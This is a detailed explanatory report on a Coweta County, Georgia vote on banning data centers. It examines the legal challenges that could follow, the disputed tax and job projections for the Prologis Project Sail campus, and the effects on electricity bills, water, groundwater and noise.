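A data center company might also argue that a county cannot shut out a lawful business. Khalilah Few, a hair stylist, brought a related claim after Clayton County's commissioners refused a permit for a salon because the area already had three hair care businesses. The Institute for Justice's *Clayton County Verified Complaint and Petition for Review to Superior Court* (2025) argues that this was not a legitimate reason and asks for a declaration, an injunction and attorneys' fees.

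A data center company could ask for the same remedies, but it would have a harder case. Supporters of Coweta's ban can cite noise, water use and the size of the buildings, which are ordinary subjects for zoning. The ban also does not apply in Newnan or the county's other cities, so it does not exclude data centers from the whole county.

No Georgia court appears to have decided whether a county can ban data centers from all its unincorporated land. The *Dobson* test favors the county, but a challenger with a good industrial site and detailed evidence of its losses would have a much stronger case than one attacking the ban in general terms.

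### Who could sue, and when

| Possible challenger | Before January 12 | After a yes vote | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coweta County | Ask a superior court to stop the election | Ask for a declaration that the result is invalid | Finding an argument that *Bailey* did not reject |
| Atlas or Prologis | Ask a superior court to stop the election | Claim a vested right, unreasonable zoning or a taking | Right to sue before the vote; evidence of reliance after it |
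| CyrusOne | Probably too early | Claim that Project Peach is exempt | Rights may differ from building to building |
| Owner of another industrial site | Probably too early | Challenge the ban as unreasonable | The land keeps its other industrial uses |
| A Coweta voter | Right to sue is uncertain | Contest the election result | Showing a problem serious enough to undo the result |

Under *Bailey*, the county has the clearest right to sue before the vote. Three commissioners could authorize a lawsuit, and three voted for Project Sail. A lawsuit could be expensive, though. McIntosh County has spent more than half a million dollars on its two lawsuits over the Sapelo zoning, The Current GA reported.

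Coweta County could still sue after the election, but waiting would limit the orders a court could give. After losing in superior court, Camden County filed an emergency motion to stop officials from certifying its spaceport vote, and the Georgia Supreme Court denied the motion two days after that vote. The court later considered whether the referendum had been lawful, so Coweta could ask for the same kind of ruling after January 12.

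Atlas would have more trouble suing before the vote. A private company generally has to show that someone is violating its own rights, and a no vote would leave Atlas's zoning unchanged. A yes vote would remove most of that difficulty.

According to FindLaw, an owner challenging a local government's refusal to rezone must sue within 30 days of the decision. Courts have not settled whether that deadline applies to a referendum, but a cautious owner would file by February 11.

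Prologis might be able to sue even if it has not completed its purchase. In Texas, a company with rights to buy land sued in federal court, claiming that Hill County's one-year data center moratorium had stripped those rights of their value. The county then replaced its blanket pause with new approval procedures, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026). This was a political retreat made before any judge ruled, and it shows that a lawsuit can change a county's policy without a court decision. However, Texas counties have much weaker zoning powers than Georgia's.

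Coweta could back down in a similar way. If Atlas sued after a yes vote, the county would be defending a result that most of its commissioners had opposed, and they might prefer to settle. The petition's organizers would probably ask to join the case, as petition signers did in Camden and McIntosh counties. Atlas would need a temporary court order to keep building during the dispute, because a yes vote takes effect even while appeals are pending.

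### What would happen to the residents' lawsuit

If the referendum passed, the county or Atlas could ask the superior court to dismiss the residents' lawsuit because the rezoning they were challenging no longer existed. The residents could ask the judge to instead pause the case until any challenge to the referendum was over. If voters rejected the measure, the case would continue, because a no vote would not correct any legal mistakes the commissioners made in April.

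The Sapelo residents also sued separately over the rezoning, and the failure of that lawsuit shows some of the obstacles such a case can face. Senior Judge F. Gates Peed dismissed it about ten weeks after the referendum, for reasons unrelated to the vote. One reason was that the residents had missed the 30-day limit for claims under the Zoning Procedures Law. A court had dismissed their first suit because it named the commissioners individually as well as the county, which a 2020 amendment to Georgia's constitution does not allow, and they refiled after the deadline.

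The Coweta plaintiffs sued 28 days after the rezoning, so they should not have that problem. They named Atlas as a defendant but not the commissioners, and the court may have to decide whether the 2020 amendment allows a private company to be sued in this kind of case.

Peed also rejected the Sapelo residents' request for a declaratory judgment (a ruling on the parties' legal rights) because it concerned the county's past conduct and would not settle any uncertainty about what the residents should do next. WSB-TV reported that the Coweta plaintiffs also want a declaratory judgment. Peed's decision does not bind a Coweta judge, but the county could make the same argument. The plaintiffs' separate request to void the rezoning might avoid that argument.

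If the plaintiffs won because of a procedural mistake, such as an unfair hearing, the commissioners could correct it and vote on the rezoning again. After a no vote in January, the county's code would not bar them from approving the same project again.

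## The dispute over tax revenue and jobs

Money was Fisher's main reason for approving Project Sail, and it is still the main argument for voting no. Supporters expect Prologis to build a campus worth about $17 billion, which the county and its schools would tax. They argue that the revenue would far exceed what the county spends on the site, and that local companies and workers would also benefit. The claim about county spending has the strongest support. The revenue is much harder to predict because most of it would come from servers that lose value quickly and from buildings that may never be built.

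### Where the estimates came from

The DRI filing put annual tax revenue at nearly $1.6 billion, about 14 times what Coweta then collected in taxes. An Atlas official told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that county officials had produced the figure, and a county spokesperson at first confirmed it. After other officials questioned the figure, the newspaper calculated a corrected figure of about $163 million.

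Prologis's estimate has also changed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported it as $100 million over 10 years in May 2025, and as about $100 million a year by the April 2026 vote. Robert Lytten, one of the residents suing the county, told WSB-TV that the developer's projection of $70 million to $100 million a year was exaggerated, and suggested $6 million to $10 million based on comparable data centers.

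### The arithmetic

Georgia taxes property on 40 percent of its market value. Local governments set their rates in mills, and one mill is $1 of tax for every $1,000 of that reduced value. Atlas valued the finished campus at $17,161,900,000, which gives a tax base of about $6.86 billion. At 24 mills, the rate the newspaper used, the annual tax would be $165 million. Rounding the campus's value to $17 billion gives the published $163 million. To raise $1.6 billion from the same base, Coweta would need a rate of more than 230 mills, so the $1.6 billion figure is probably the result of a misplaced decimal point.

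The rate of 24 mills may be too high. *Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2025), which Prologis commissioned from Economic Impact Group, uses the county and school tax rates current at the time. It does not list those rates, but its tables allow a rough calculation. It assumes that all tax on equipment is waived in the first year, which leaves about $2.56 million in tax on what appear to be two buildings, worth $348 million. Georgia taxes property on 40% of its value, so the rate works out at about 18.4 mills. The analysis leaves out the separate rate that repays bonds, so the full rate would be somewhat higher.

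Both calculations treat the whole $17 billion as taxable every year, but servers lose value quickly, which reduces the taxable value. The consultants assumed that each building would cost $174 million and hold $1.925 billion of equipment when it opened, so equipment would make up more than 90 percent of the campus's initial value. The table uses these assumptions to show how much the result can change, before any tax breaks.

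| Situation | Annual tax at 18.4 mills | Annual tax at 24 mills |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas's full $17.16 billion is taxable | $126 million | $165 million |
| Nine buildings, equipment at half its purchase price | $75 million | $98 million |
| Four buildings, equipment at half its purchase price | $33 million | $44 million |
| Nine buildings with no equipment | $12 million | $15 million |

Lytten's estimate is lower than the tax on nine empty buildings, so it is too low for a finished campus unless the county badly undervalued the property or waived most of the tax. But it is reasonable for the early years. The consultants projected that the county and schools together would gain about $8 million in the third year and $9 million in the fourth.

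### What the $100 million figure measures

Economic Impact Group projected revenue over 21 years. The last of the nine buildings would open in the ninth year. The consultants assumed that owners would replace most of the equipment every four years, at prices rising 3 percent a year. Those replacements account for most of the difference between the projection's $112 billion in total investment and the $17 billion in the DRI filing.

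They also assumed a tax abatement, in which local authorities would waive part of the tax. In the model, each building's owner pays no tax on its equipment in the first year, and the discount then shrinks by 10 percentage points a year. The last column below shows what would be left for the county and schools after the abatement and the cost of extra public services.

| Year | Revenue before abatement | Net gain to county and schools |
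|---|---|---|
| 0 | $27 million | $3 million |
| 5 | $58 million | $23 million |
| 10 | $110 million | $73 million |
| 11 | $77 million | $57 million |
| 20 | $146 million | $145 million |
| Average over 21 years | $86 million | $62 million |

The figure of $100 million a year is closest to the projected revenue in year 10, before the abatement. Revenue would be unusually high that year because the owners of several buildings would have just installed new servers, and it would drop by almost a third the next year. These swings continue throughout the projection, so the county could not safely commit all of a good year's revenue to permanent salaries.

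The amounts also include inflation. At 3 percent a year, the $73 million gain in year 10 would buy what about $54 million buys at the start. The consultants estimate that the entire 21-year gain has a present value, or worth today, of $444 million.

Schools would receive about two thirds of the money. The county government would receive an average of $21 million a year after the abatement and costs, about a fifth of the $108 million in tax revenue that WSB-TV reported for the county's 2024 fiscal year. A local columnist equated $100 million with one fifth of the combined county and school budget, which implies a budget of around $500 million. The average gain of $62 million for the county and schools together would be about an eighth of that.

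The schools might keep less than projected because Georgia's school funding formula gives less state aid to districts with more taxable property, an effect the consultants did not mention. But they also left out the sales tax on the campus's electricity, which could add substantial revenue because the site needs about 900 megawatts.

### Whether Prologis will build it all

All of these projections depend on Prologis completing nine buildings on schedule and finding tenants for them. Demand in Atlanta was strong in mid-2026. But Hansen (2026), in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*, reported that over a few weeks in November, investors became less enthusiastic about data centers and voters elected more of the industry's critics. A slowdown would probably hurt the later buildings most, and they account for much of the projected revenue.

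*The Data Center Lottery Ticket*, a column in The Citizen replying to Fisher, argued that construction projects often miss their original schedules and that the nine buildings might not all be running by year 10, "if ever." The columnist also suggested that smaller, cheaper equipment could leave some buildings unused, and compared data centers to shopping malls, which once looked like reliable sources of tax revenue.

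The doubts about the schedule are well founded. The argument about smaller equipment is weaker, since companies have so far used better chips to do more computing, not to save space. But revenue could fall even if every building stayed full. If tenants kept their servers for six years instead of four, more of the equipment would be old and have little taxable value. Revenue would also fall if replacements cost less than the consultants assumed.

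Supporters can reply that the project would be worthwhile even if it missed its targets. Chad Caldwell, the head of a local paving company, told the newspaper in April that the taxes would be tremendous "even if it generates half of what they say it's going to generate." Half of the projected average gain would be about $31 million a year for the county and its schools, though it would take years to arrive.

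### What other Georgia data centers pay

Georgia has few large campuses old enough to test these projections. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* (2026) examined several:

- In Fayetteville, in the county next to Coweta, a multibillion-dollar campus built by QTS was paying $1.2 million a year in property taxes. It had paid $36,000 in 2021. Only one building was complete, and the head of the local development authority expected the community to start seeing the benefits in 2027 or 2028.
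- Fulton County valued a four-building QTS campus in Atlanta at about $223 million, although company officials had called it a multibillion-dollar investment.
- In Union City, the Development Authority of Fulton County gave a $1.8 billion Microsoft project a $75 million tax break. It estimated that local governments would still collect $198 million.

If Coweta's assessors valued the campus's nine buildings at the Fulton average, the campus would bring in about $4 million to $5 million a year, less than Lytten's estimate. Critics say Fulton routinely undervalues large commercial properties, while the county's chief appraiser says its values meet state standards. The $223 million may also leave out servers, which owners usually report separately. Coweta's revenue would depend heavily on an accurate list of the equipment and what it cost.

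The University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government, which studied data centers for the state auditor, offers a more favorable comparison. It combined a few metro Atlanta projects into one "representative" campus with three buildings, worth more than $2 billion. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) puts the annual tax bill for that campus at $33.6 million, of which local governments would waive $5.9 million.

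The institute's $33.6 million figure is a poor basis for estimating Project Sail's taxes, because a bill that size on $2 billion of property implies a rate of about 42 mills, far above either estimate for Coweta. At Coweta's rates, the same campus would owe $15 million to $19 million. The institute calculated the bill from the property's value, so the figure may differ from what governments actually collected.

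The county has the most control over the tax abatement. The one Economic Impact Group assumed in its model would cost the county and schools $488 million over 18 years, more than a quarter of the revenue, but officials could offer less or nothing. Lynn McKee, who runs the commercial real estate program at Georgia State University, told the newspaper that because data centers create few jobs, a community would be "stupid to give away a bunch of your real estate taxes." In January 2026 Microsoft said it would stop asking for local tax breaks, which suggests that at least some companies will build without them.

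### Public services and the comparison with houses

Data centers bring few residents, so they add little to the cost of schools and other services. Economic Impact Group expected Project Sail to attract 75 new households and 49 public school students. It estimated the extra cost to the county and schools at about $12.5 million over 21 years, under 1 percent of the revenue.

That estimate may be too low. The consultants multiplied the average cost of services by the number of new people, a method that works better for houses than for an industrial campus. The estimate includes about $116,000 a year for public safety and would not cover special firefighting equipment or road damage from a decade of construction. But even if the costs were ten times higher, they would take less than a tenth of the revenue left after the abatement.

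Fisher made the same point by comparing the campus with housing. He told The Citizen that the government spends $1.16 on services for every dollar of revenue from a new house, and that the land would otherwise probably be used for 585 houses priced between $500,000 and $700,000. By his figures, and assuming an average price of $600,000, those houses would bring in roughly $2.6 million to $3.4 million a year in property tax. If services for them cost 16 percent more than that, the government would lose about half a million dollars a year.

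This loss is tiny beside the revenue Fisher expects from the data center, so avoiding houses adds almost nothing to his financial case. That case depends on whether his estimate of more than $100 million a year is right. He based the estimate on current tax rates and his own assumptions about the campus's assessed value. He checked his thinking with developers and with officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers have operated for decades. Loudoun's many finished data centers can show what a mature industry pays, but Coweta would take years to reach that stage.

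Fisher also hopes to spend some of the money buying and restoring rural land, which he said would take tens of millions of dollars every year. He called the project "a half step back and go three forward." Based on the consultants' figures, the county government's own share would not reach $20 million a year until year 10, and roads and public safety would compete for it. The county seems unlikely to be able to afford a conservation program on that scale before the late 2030s, and may not be able to even then.

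### Georgia's sales tax exemption

The state gives up tax revenue on data centers, while local governments gain revenue from them. Since 2018, Georgia has exempted qualifying data centers from state and local sales tax on servers, related equipment and some construction materials. To qualify, a company must make a minimum investment and create a minimum number of jobs. The exemption runs until December 31, 2031, according to Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm.

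Its cost has grown much faster than officials expected:

| Period | State estimate of lost revenue |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $10 million |
| Fiscal year 2025 | $474 million |
| Fiscal year 2026, first estimate | $327 million |
| Fiscal year 2026, revised estimate | $2.5 billion |

The Governor's Office of Planning and Budget made both 2026 estimates, eight months apart (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The other two come from the Vinson Institute's study, which projected a much lower $625 million for the following year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). One year's growth can't easily explain such a wide gap, so the two offices probably used different data or methods. The cost is large and rising even by the lower estimates.

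The institute estimated that 70 percent of Georgia's data centers would exist without the exemption. By that estimate, the state gives up tax on every qualifying project to attract about three in ten. The institute credited the exemption with activity that brought in $41.5 million in state taxes in fiscal year 2025, less than a tenth of what the exemption cost.

Project Sail could add a lot to that cost. Equipping all nine buildings once would cost about $17.3 billion at the consultants' prices. Georgia's state sales tax is 4 percent, so the state could give up nearly $700 million on the first round of servers. The amount would probably be smaller, because tenants would buy much of the equipment after the exemption is due to expire. Taxpayers across Georgia would share this loss, so Coweta residents would bear only a small part of it, while the property tax would stay in the county.

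Matt Brass, a Republican state senator who lives near the site, voted for the exemption in 2018 but later turned against it. He told Bloomberg Government that local opposition to the project "probably flipped me 100% on the issue." In 2026 he sponsored Senate Bill 410, which would have ended the tax break for new data centers early. The Senate passed it 32 to 21 on March 6, the Georgia Recorder (2026) reported. The House then left the repeal out of its final tax package, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push* (2026). In 2024, Governor Brian Kemp had vetoed an earlier attempt to pause the exemption.

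Legislators did not return to the subject at their June special session, whose limited agenda is summarized in the Georgia Municipal Association's *General Assembly Concludes Special Session* (2026). The exemption therefore remained in force in early December, but it may not last until 2031. *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test*, by Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), reports that Governor-elect Bottoms wants new limits on data center tax breaks. She plans an executive order pausing incentives and a push for repeal, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Bottoms Pledges Data Center Crackdown as First Major Test* (2026). Repeal would still need the votes of legislators who declined to pass it in April.

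Ending this exemption would not be enough to make data centers pay sales tax. A second tax break, which lasts until 2028, covers technology companies that spend at least $15 million a year on computer equipment. If legislators extended it and let the data center exemption lapse, data centers would switch to it, according to a state-commissioned study described in *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia* (Tagami, 2026). The second tax break was already expected to cost the state $144.6 million in 2026 and generate less than $3 million in new tax revenue.

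The January vote will not change either exemption. If the state repealed both, some tenants might choose another state, making Prologis less likely to fill all nine buildings. Most tenants would probably still come, based on the institute's 70 percent estimate.

### Permanent and construction jobs

Prologis expects the finished campus to employ about 270 people, with a total payroll of nearly $23 million, or about $85,000 per employee. The jobs would pay well, but there would be only one for every three acres of the site.

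The promised number of jobs may be somewhat high. Mansour, in *Economic and Labor Market Impacts*, studied a proposed $5.2 billion data center in Columbus, Georgia, for a research center at Columbus State University. He assumed 90 permanent employees for a facility using 600 megawatts. At that ratio, Project Sail would have about 135. But staffing also depends on the number of buildings and tenants, so Project Sail's nine buildings might need more people than that ratio suggests.

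Construction would temporarily employ many more people. Mansour estimated that $1.3 billion of construction in Columbus would need about 2,300 workers a year over three years, or 1,400 a year over five. Economic Impact Group's figures put the cost of Project Sail's buildings at about $1.6 billion. At Mansour's ratio of workers to spending, that would support roughly 850 workers a year for ten years. The number could be much higher, because Mansour counted a quarter of the total investment as construction, while the Prologis consultants counted only about 8 percent.

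Local firms would have a good chance at some of this work, particularly concrete, paving and grading. They would have little part in supplying the servers, which come from manufacturers elsewhere. Specialized workers might also have to come from outside the county. The three-year schedule in Columbus would require 321 construction managers in a region where only 361 people do that job. Coweta can draw on the much larger Atlanta workforce, but many of the wages would then go to people who live in other counties.

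In December 2025, Georgia's auditors credited the sales tax exemption with 5,471 jobs in running data centers. They cut this to 1,641 in January 2026, according to GPB's *Error in state auditors data center review inflated job production* (2026). Staff told WSB-TV that they had made a calculation error while writing the summary. The corrected number is 30 percent of the original, so the original probably counted jobs at every data center in the state, including the 70 percent that would have come without the exemption. The auditors also credited the exemption with 8,505 construction jobs. An industry association claims a far larger number, more than 176,000 jobs supported by data centers in Georgia, but this is little help in estimating how many people would work at Sargent.

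### What the county would give up with a yes vote

A yes vote could cost the county and schools a future gain from Project Sail, which Prologis's consultants projected would average $62 million a year. It would not reduce current revenue from the project, because the campus does not exist. The loss would be slightly smaller than the projected gain, because the owner would still pay tax on the land and on whatever replaced the campus.

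The loss would also depend on how long the ban lasted. If the commissioners later reversed it and Prologis built the same campus two years late, the delay would reduce the $444 million present value by about $63 million at the consultants' discount rate. If Prologis built somewhere else instead, Coweta would lose the full $444 million.

The ban would also put revenue from other sites at risk. Project Peach, a $1 billion development, would bring in about $7 million to $10 million a year if taxed at full value, and less as its equipment aged or if officials granted an abatement. The county could still collect that money if a court let CyrusOne finish the project.

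Coweta would also give up revenue from data centers on land already zoned for industry. Nobody has published an estimate of that revenue. Warehouses and factories could still use the land and would probably employ more people per acre, but their equipment is rarely worth nearly as much as a data center's servers. For voters who object mainly to the Sargent location, this loss is the hardest to justify, because banning data centers on industrial land would not protect any more of the county's rural land.

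## The dispute over electricity, water, noise and rural land

Opponents of Project Sail say the campus would raise power bills, strain the water supply, disturb its neighbors and bring heavy industry to the countryside. The water objection was serious when Atlas filed its first plans, but a design change has since resolved most of it. The objection about rural land is the strongest, though it applies much more to this site than to data centers in general.

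### Electricity and household bills

The 900-megawatt campus would use 7.9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if it always ran at full load. Actual use would be lower because servers are not always busy. At 80 percent of full load, the campus would use about 6.3 terawatt-hours. DeSmog compared its demand to that of about 700,000 Georgia homes.

Plant Yates alone could not supply the campus. It can generate about 800 megawatts at its peak, according to Chattahoochee Riverkeeper, which puts the campus's peak demand at 910 megawatts. Georgia Power is building three more gas units at the plant, but Yates feeds a grid that serves many other customers. Building the campus next to the plant would shorten its connection to the grid but would not reduce the amount of new generation the state needs.

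In 2022 Georgia Power expected to need 400 more megawatts of electricity over seven years, and by 2025 it expected to need 8,500, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025). In December 2025 the commission, whose five elected members regulate the utility, approved an expansion of about 10,000 megawatts. Georgia Power told DeSmog that data centers would use about 80 percent of the added capacity.

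Construction would cost $16.3 billion. Newsday reported that commission staff expected customers to pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including interest and the utility's guaranteed profit. Project Sail's demand equals about 9 percent of the new capacity, and the same share of customers' payments would be roughly $5 billion.

Opponents fear that households will end up paying part of the cost of supplying data centers with electricity. A utility recovers the cost of a power plant from its customers over decades. If a data center pays for everything built to serve it, other customers lose nothing and may gain, because one more large customer shares the grid's fixed costs. But if the data center closes early or never opens, the remaining customers still have to pay for the plant.

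In January 2025, the Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) adopted a rule for new customers that use more than 100 megawatts. Georgia Power can charge them for the power plants and lines needed to serve them, as well as for work at their own sites. It can also require longer contracts and minimum bills, which a customer owes even if it uses little power. The commission told the utility to use this discretion so that existing customers pay none of the cost of serving the new ones.

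Georgia Power says large users will more than cover their costs and that residents' bills could fall significantly from 2029. Its chief executive made a similar case in an opinion article, *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia* (Greene, 2026). The utility's parent company has a stake in the outcome, since data centers helped raise its profits in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026).

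Critics want stronger guarantees. Georgia has no consumer utility counsel (an official who represents ratepayers), and legislators failed to pass protections for households (Durand, 2026, *Data center expansion in Georgia has implications for consumers’ power bills*). Rates fell slightly in 2026, but according to Krugman (2026, *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren’t Likely to Last*), regulatory filings show how data center costs could still reach consumers.

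The large-user rule offers protection, but how much depends on contracts that the public may not be able to read. *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the commission's staff approved Georgia Power's contract to supply an OpenAI data center near Savannah, adding new terms on transparency and ratepayer protection. The published contract was entirely redacted, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator for the first time* (2026). A contract would also have to last a long time to cover plants that customers will be paying off for decades.

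The commission has frozen Georgia Power's base rates through 2028. The freeze will do little to protect households from the cost of serving Project Sail, which would still be in its early stages when the freeze ends. Democrats will hold three of the commission's five seats from January 2027, so the rules could change before the campus opens.

The Coweta vote will have little effect on electricity bills. Georgia Power spreads its costs across customers throughout the state, so a household in Newnan could help pay to supply power to a data center near Savannah, just as it could for one in Sargent. A ban would reduce the risk of higher bills only if the companies that would have used Project Sail built outside Georgia Power's system instead.

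### New power lines

Georgia Power plans to build a 35-mile, 500-kilovolt transmission line from Fayette County through Fulton and Coweta to Plant Wansley in Heard County. Clearing is due to start in early 2027, and the utility expects to finish the line in the second quarter of 2028, according to its *Ashley Park* page.

The project follows an existing power line, but the utility needs a wider strip of land. It must acquire more than 300 parcels, CBS News reported in *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home*. About 30 homes will have to be removed, according to Tom's Hardware's *30 Georgia homes are being acquired via sale or eminent domain*. Cynthia Van Epps of Palmetto expects the new wires to run about 12 feet from her bedroom window. "This house wasn't for sale," she told GPB News, which supplied the story to The Macon Melody (*Georgia Power has a massive plan for new power lines*).

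Georgia law lets Georgia Power take land by eminent domain if an owner will not sell. The utility calls this a last resort and says it does so in less than 1 percent of its land transactions. That figure does not show how many owners sold because they expected to lose their land anyway.

Many residents blame data centers for the line. Georgia Power says the line is not being built for any specific customer, but it also told CBS News that 70 to 80 percent of the line's power would help serve data centers. Both statements can be true, because the line would strengthen a grid that several campuses use. Georgia Power's ten-year plan for new lines has grown from about 50 miles in 2022 to 1,065 miles. An attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center attributes the increase to the data center boom.

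The link to Project Sail is weaker. As of May 2026, Georgia Power had no contract to supply the campus, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The data center boom is transforming Georgia* (2026). Prologis told the newspaper that it was not involved in the line and had chosen the Sargent site partly to avoid needing new lines. A yes vote would therefore probably not save any of the 30 homes.

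Steve Swope of Citizens for Rural Coweta agrees that the site would spare Prologis from building long lines, but he sees this as a way for the company to save money to the detriment of the neighbors. He told The Citizen that such lines cost roughly $1 million a mile. At that price, 20 miles of line would cost $20 million, about 0.1 percent of the $17 billion project. Even if the price were several times higher, avoiding years of disputes with landowners would probably matter more to Prologis than the construction cost.

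Swope would prefer a site in the industrial areas along Interstate 85, but he says a campus there would need new high-voltage lines. If so, other landowners would lose property so that Sargent residents could keep their woods. This is the strongest argument for the Sargent site, and opponents have not really answered it.

### Water

Data centers need cooling because servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Evaporative cooling removes this heat by evaporating water, and it can lose up to 80 percent of the water to the air. A closed-loop system pumps a mixture of water and glycol through a sealed circuit to carry heat from the equipment outdoors. This uses far less water but more electricity, and it costs more to install, according to *Data Center Development from a Water Perspective* (Johnson and Benoit, 2026), a presentation by two water planners for metro Atlanta.

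The water-use figures in Atlas's Development of Regional Impact filing suggest evaporative cooling. Chattahoochee Riverkeeper's latest figures are much lower, almost certainly because Prologis has switched to a closed-loop design, which the county's draft ordinance required.

| Gallons a day at full operation | DRI filing, December 2024 | Design as of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Water supplied | 9.1 million | 300,000 |
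| Lost to evaporation | about 6 million | about 100,000 |
| Sent to the sewer | 3.03 million | about 200,000 |
| Share of the county water authority's river permit | about 34 percent | about 1 percent |

The last row uses the Coweta County Water and Sewerage Authority's permit limit of 27 million gallons a day from the Chattahoochee River, which Chattahoochee Riverkeeper reported in January 2025. That limit includes water other customers already use, so the campus would take a larger share of what is left. Metro Atlanta is also prone to drought and has one of the smallest surface water supplies of any large American metro area, which would have made the original plan very hard to justify.

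The new figure of 300,000 gallons a day is much easier to accommodate. Planners allow about 100 gallons a day per person, so the campus would use as much water as about 3,000 people, compared with 91,000 under the original plan. Commissioner Jeff Fisher expected 585 houses on the land if the data center project failed. At 2.7 people per house, they would use about 160,000 gallons a day, a little over half as much as the campus.

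The Atlanta Focal still used the old figure of 9.1 million gallons in its November report on the election and didn't mention the change. In March, Swope said the campus would use more water and electricity than Hyundai's car plant near Savannah. The claim about water was more plausible when the request was for 9.1 million gallons.

Prologis has sometimes made its water use sound smaller than it is. Its website says a building with closed-loop cooling uses about as much water a day as "a single car wash." Project Sail's 300,000 gallons a day works out to about 33,000 for each of its nine buildings, which is far more than it takes to wash one car, though the comparison makes more sense if Prologis means a car wash business. Johnson and Benoit give a typical range of 5,000 to 50,000 gallons a day for closed-loop projects in the region, so Project Sail would use a lot for its type, but it is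 also unusually large.

Other developers have made similar changes. The Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District's *Data Center Trends in Metro Atlanta and Considerations for Local Communities* describes an unnamed project whose developer cut its water request from 9 million gallons a day to 390,000 by choosing closed-loop cooling.

Closed-loop systems would offset some of their water savings by increasing water use elsewhere, because they need more electricity and many power plants use water for cooling. Experts made this point about the OpenAI project in *How much water will Effingham's OpenAI data center need?* (Landers, 2026). The effect on Coweta would depend on which plants supplied the extra power.

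The bigger uncertainty is whether Prologis would have to stay at 300,000 gallons a day. News reports on the rezoning's 17 conditions do not mention a daily limit. A closed-loop requirement would rule out anything close to the original demand, but a limit in the water authority's service agreement would protect residents better.

### The QTS campus in Fayette County

Opponents of Project Sail often cite the QTS campus in Fayetteville as a warning. The campus could eventually have 7 million square feet of data centers on 615 acres. It became notorious because Fayette County had failed to bill QTS for some of the water it used.

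Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) attributes the failure to a change of equipment. While replacing 33,000 customers' meters, county officials found some that were not connected to the new billing system. The county then charged QTS for its past water use at the construction rate of $6.46 per 1,000 gallons, twice the normal retail price, and QTS paid.

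The county says QTS used less than 1 percent of the water system's production over the previous year. The system produces about 17.3 million gallons a day, so QTS used less than 173,000. A comparison with Coweta's plans shows how much the cooling design matters:

- Fayette may produce up to 22.8 million gallons a day, which leaves about 5.5 million to spare. Project Sail's original demand would have used all of that and another 3.6 million gallons.
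- Project Sail's current demand would take about 5 percent of the spare capacity.

Fayette's figures suggest that the problem was poor metering more than a shortage of water, though they come from the government that made the billing mistake. They do not show what a finished campus uses, because QTS had completed only one building and was still using water for construction. Coweta could avoid the same metering problem by checking every meter before construction begins and publishing the monthly totals.

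Fayette County also says the project has not affected household water pressure and that the county's public water system has no wells. This is reassuring for the system's customers, but it does not address private wells, which many people living near Project Sail worry about.

Erosion at the QTS site may be a more useful warning. Chattahoochee Riverkeeper says it has been hard to control. When builders clear a large area, rain can wash loose soil into streams, where it clouds the water and buries the places where fish and insects live. Soil at Sargent would wash into Wahoo Creek, which joins the Chattahoochee upstream of McIntosh Reserve Park and Chattahoochee Bend State Park. Riverkeeper plans to keep testing the creek's water.

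### Groundwater and wetlands

The residents suing the county say the site is in a significant groundwater recharge area, contrary to Atlas's DRI filing. Building on such land can affect wells because roofs and pavement send more rain into drains and streams instead of the ground, and spilled fuel or chemicals can seep into the groundwater.

If state maps show part of the site in a recharge area, the filing was wrong. That would not prove that neighbors' wells would run low, because the campus would get its water from the county authority instead of pumping it from the same ground. Buildings and other development would cover only about a fifth of the land, or 166 acres. The risk depends largely on whether those acres are in the recharge area and where the developer would store diesel for the generators.

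The effect on wetlands is also uncertain. According to the lawsuit, wetlands cover as many as 103 acres, about an eighth of the site. The developer might be able to leave them all in the undeveloped part, but nobody can tell without comparing a wetland survey to the final site plan. An environmental study before the rezoning could have answered these questions, but the county dropped the requirement for one from its ordinance. Opponents have shown that the county approved the project without enough information about groundwater, but not that the project would cause serious harm.

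### Noise and backup generators

Most of the constant noise from a data center comes from cooling equipment. Closed-loop cooling uses less water but can be noisier, because fans have to remove heat that evaporating water would otherwise carry away.

Jackie Lassetter, who lives near the site, traveled to Nevada with her daughter in 2025 to see one of the country's largest data centers, and DeSmog described the "strange hum" there. That description can't be used to estimate how loud Project Sail would be at the nearest house, because the noise level depends on the equipment, the land and the distance.

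The county's main protection against noise is its 300-foot buffer. Sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it would be about 12 decibels quieter at a house 1,200 feet away than at the edge of the buffer, which most people would judge to be less than half as loud. Sound from a long row of fans fades more slowly, so 300 feet may offer less protection than it appears to.

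The ordinance also sets noise limits, which the county tightened on its consultant's advice. News reports have not given the limits in decibels. A local rule in Johnson and Benoit's notes instead requires powered equipment within 1,500 feet of homes to be muffled or enclosed so that residents cannot plainly hear it at night. Neighbors would understand that rule more easily than a decibel limit, but inspectors would find it harder to measure.

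Neither side in Coweta appears to have published sound readings from an operating campus. Night measurements at property lines near the completed QTS building would be more informative than the opponents' descriptions or the developer's assurances. Without such measurements, neighbors of the site can reasonably worry about noise, but there is little basis for saying how far it would carry.

Backup generators are louder but run much less often, mainly during tests and power failures. Large diesel generators commonly produce two or three megawatts each, so backing up all 900 megawatts would take roughly 300 to 450 of them. Their exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides, which can harm people's lungs.

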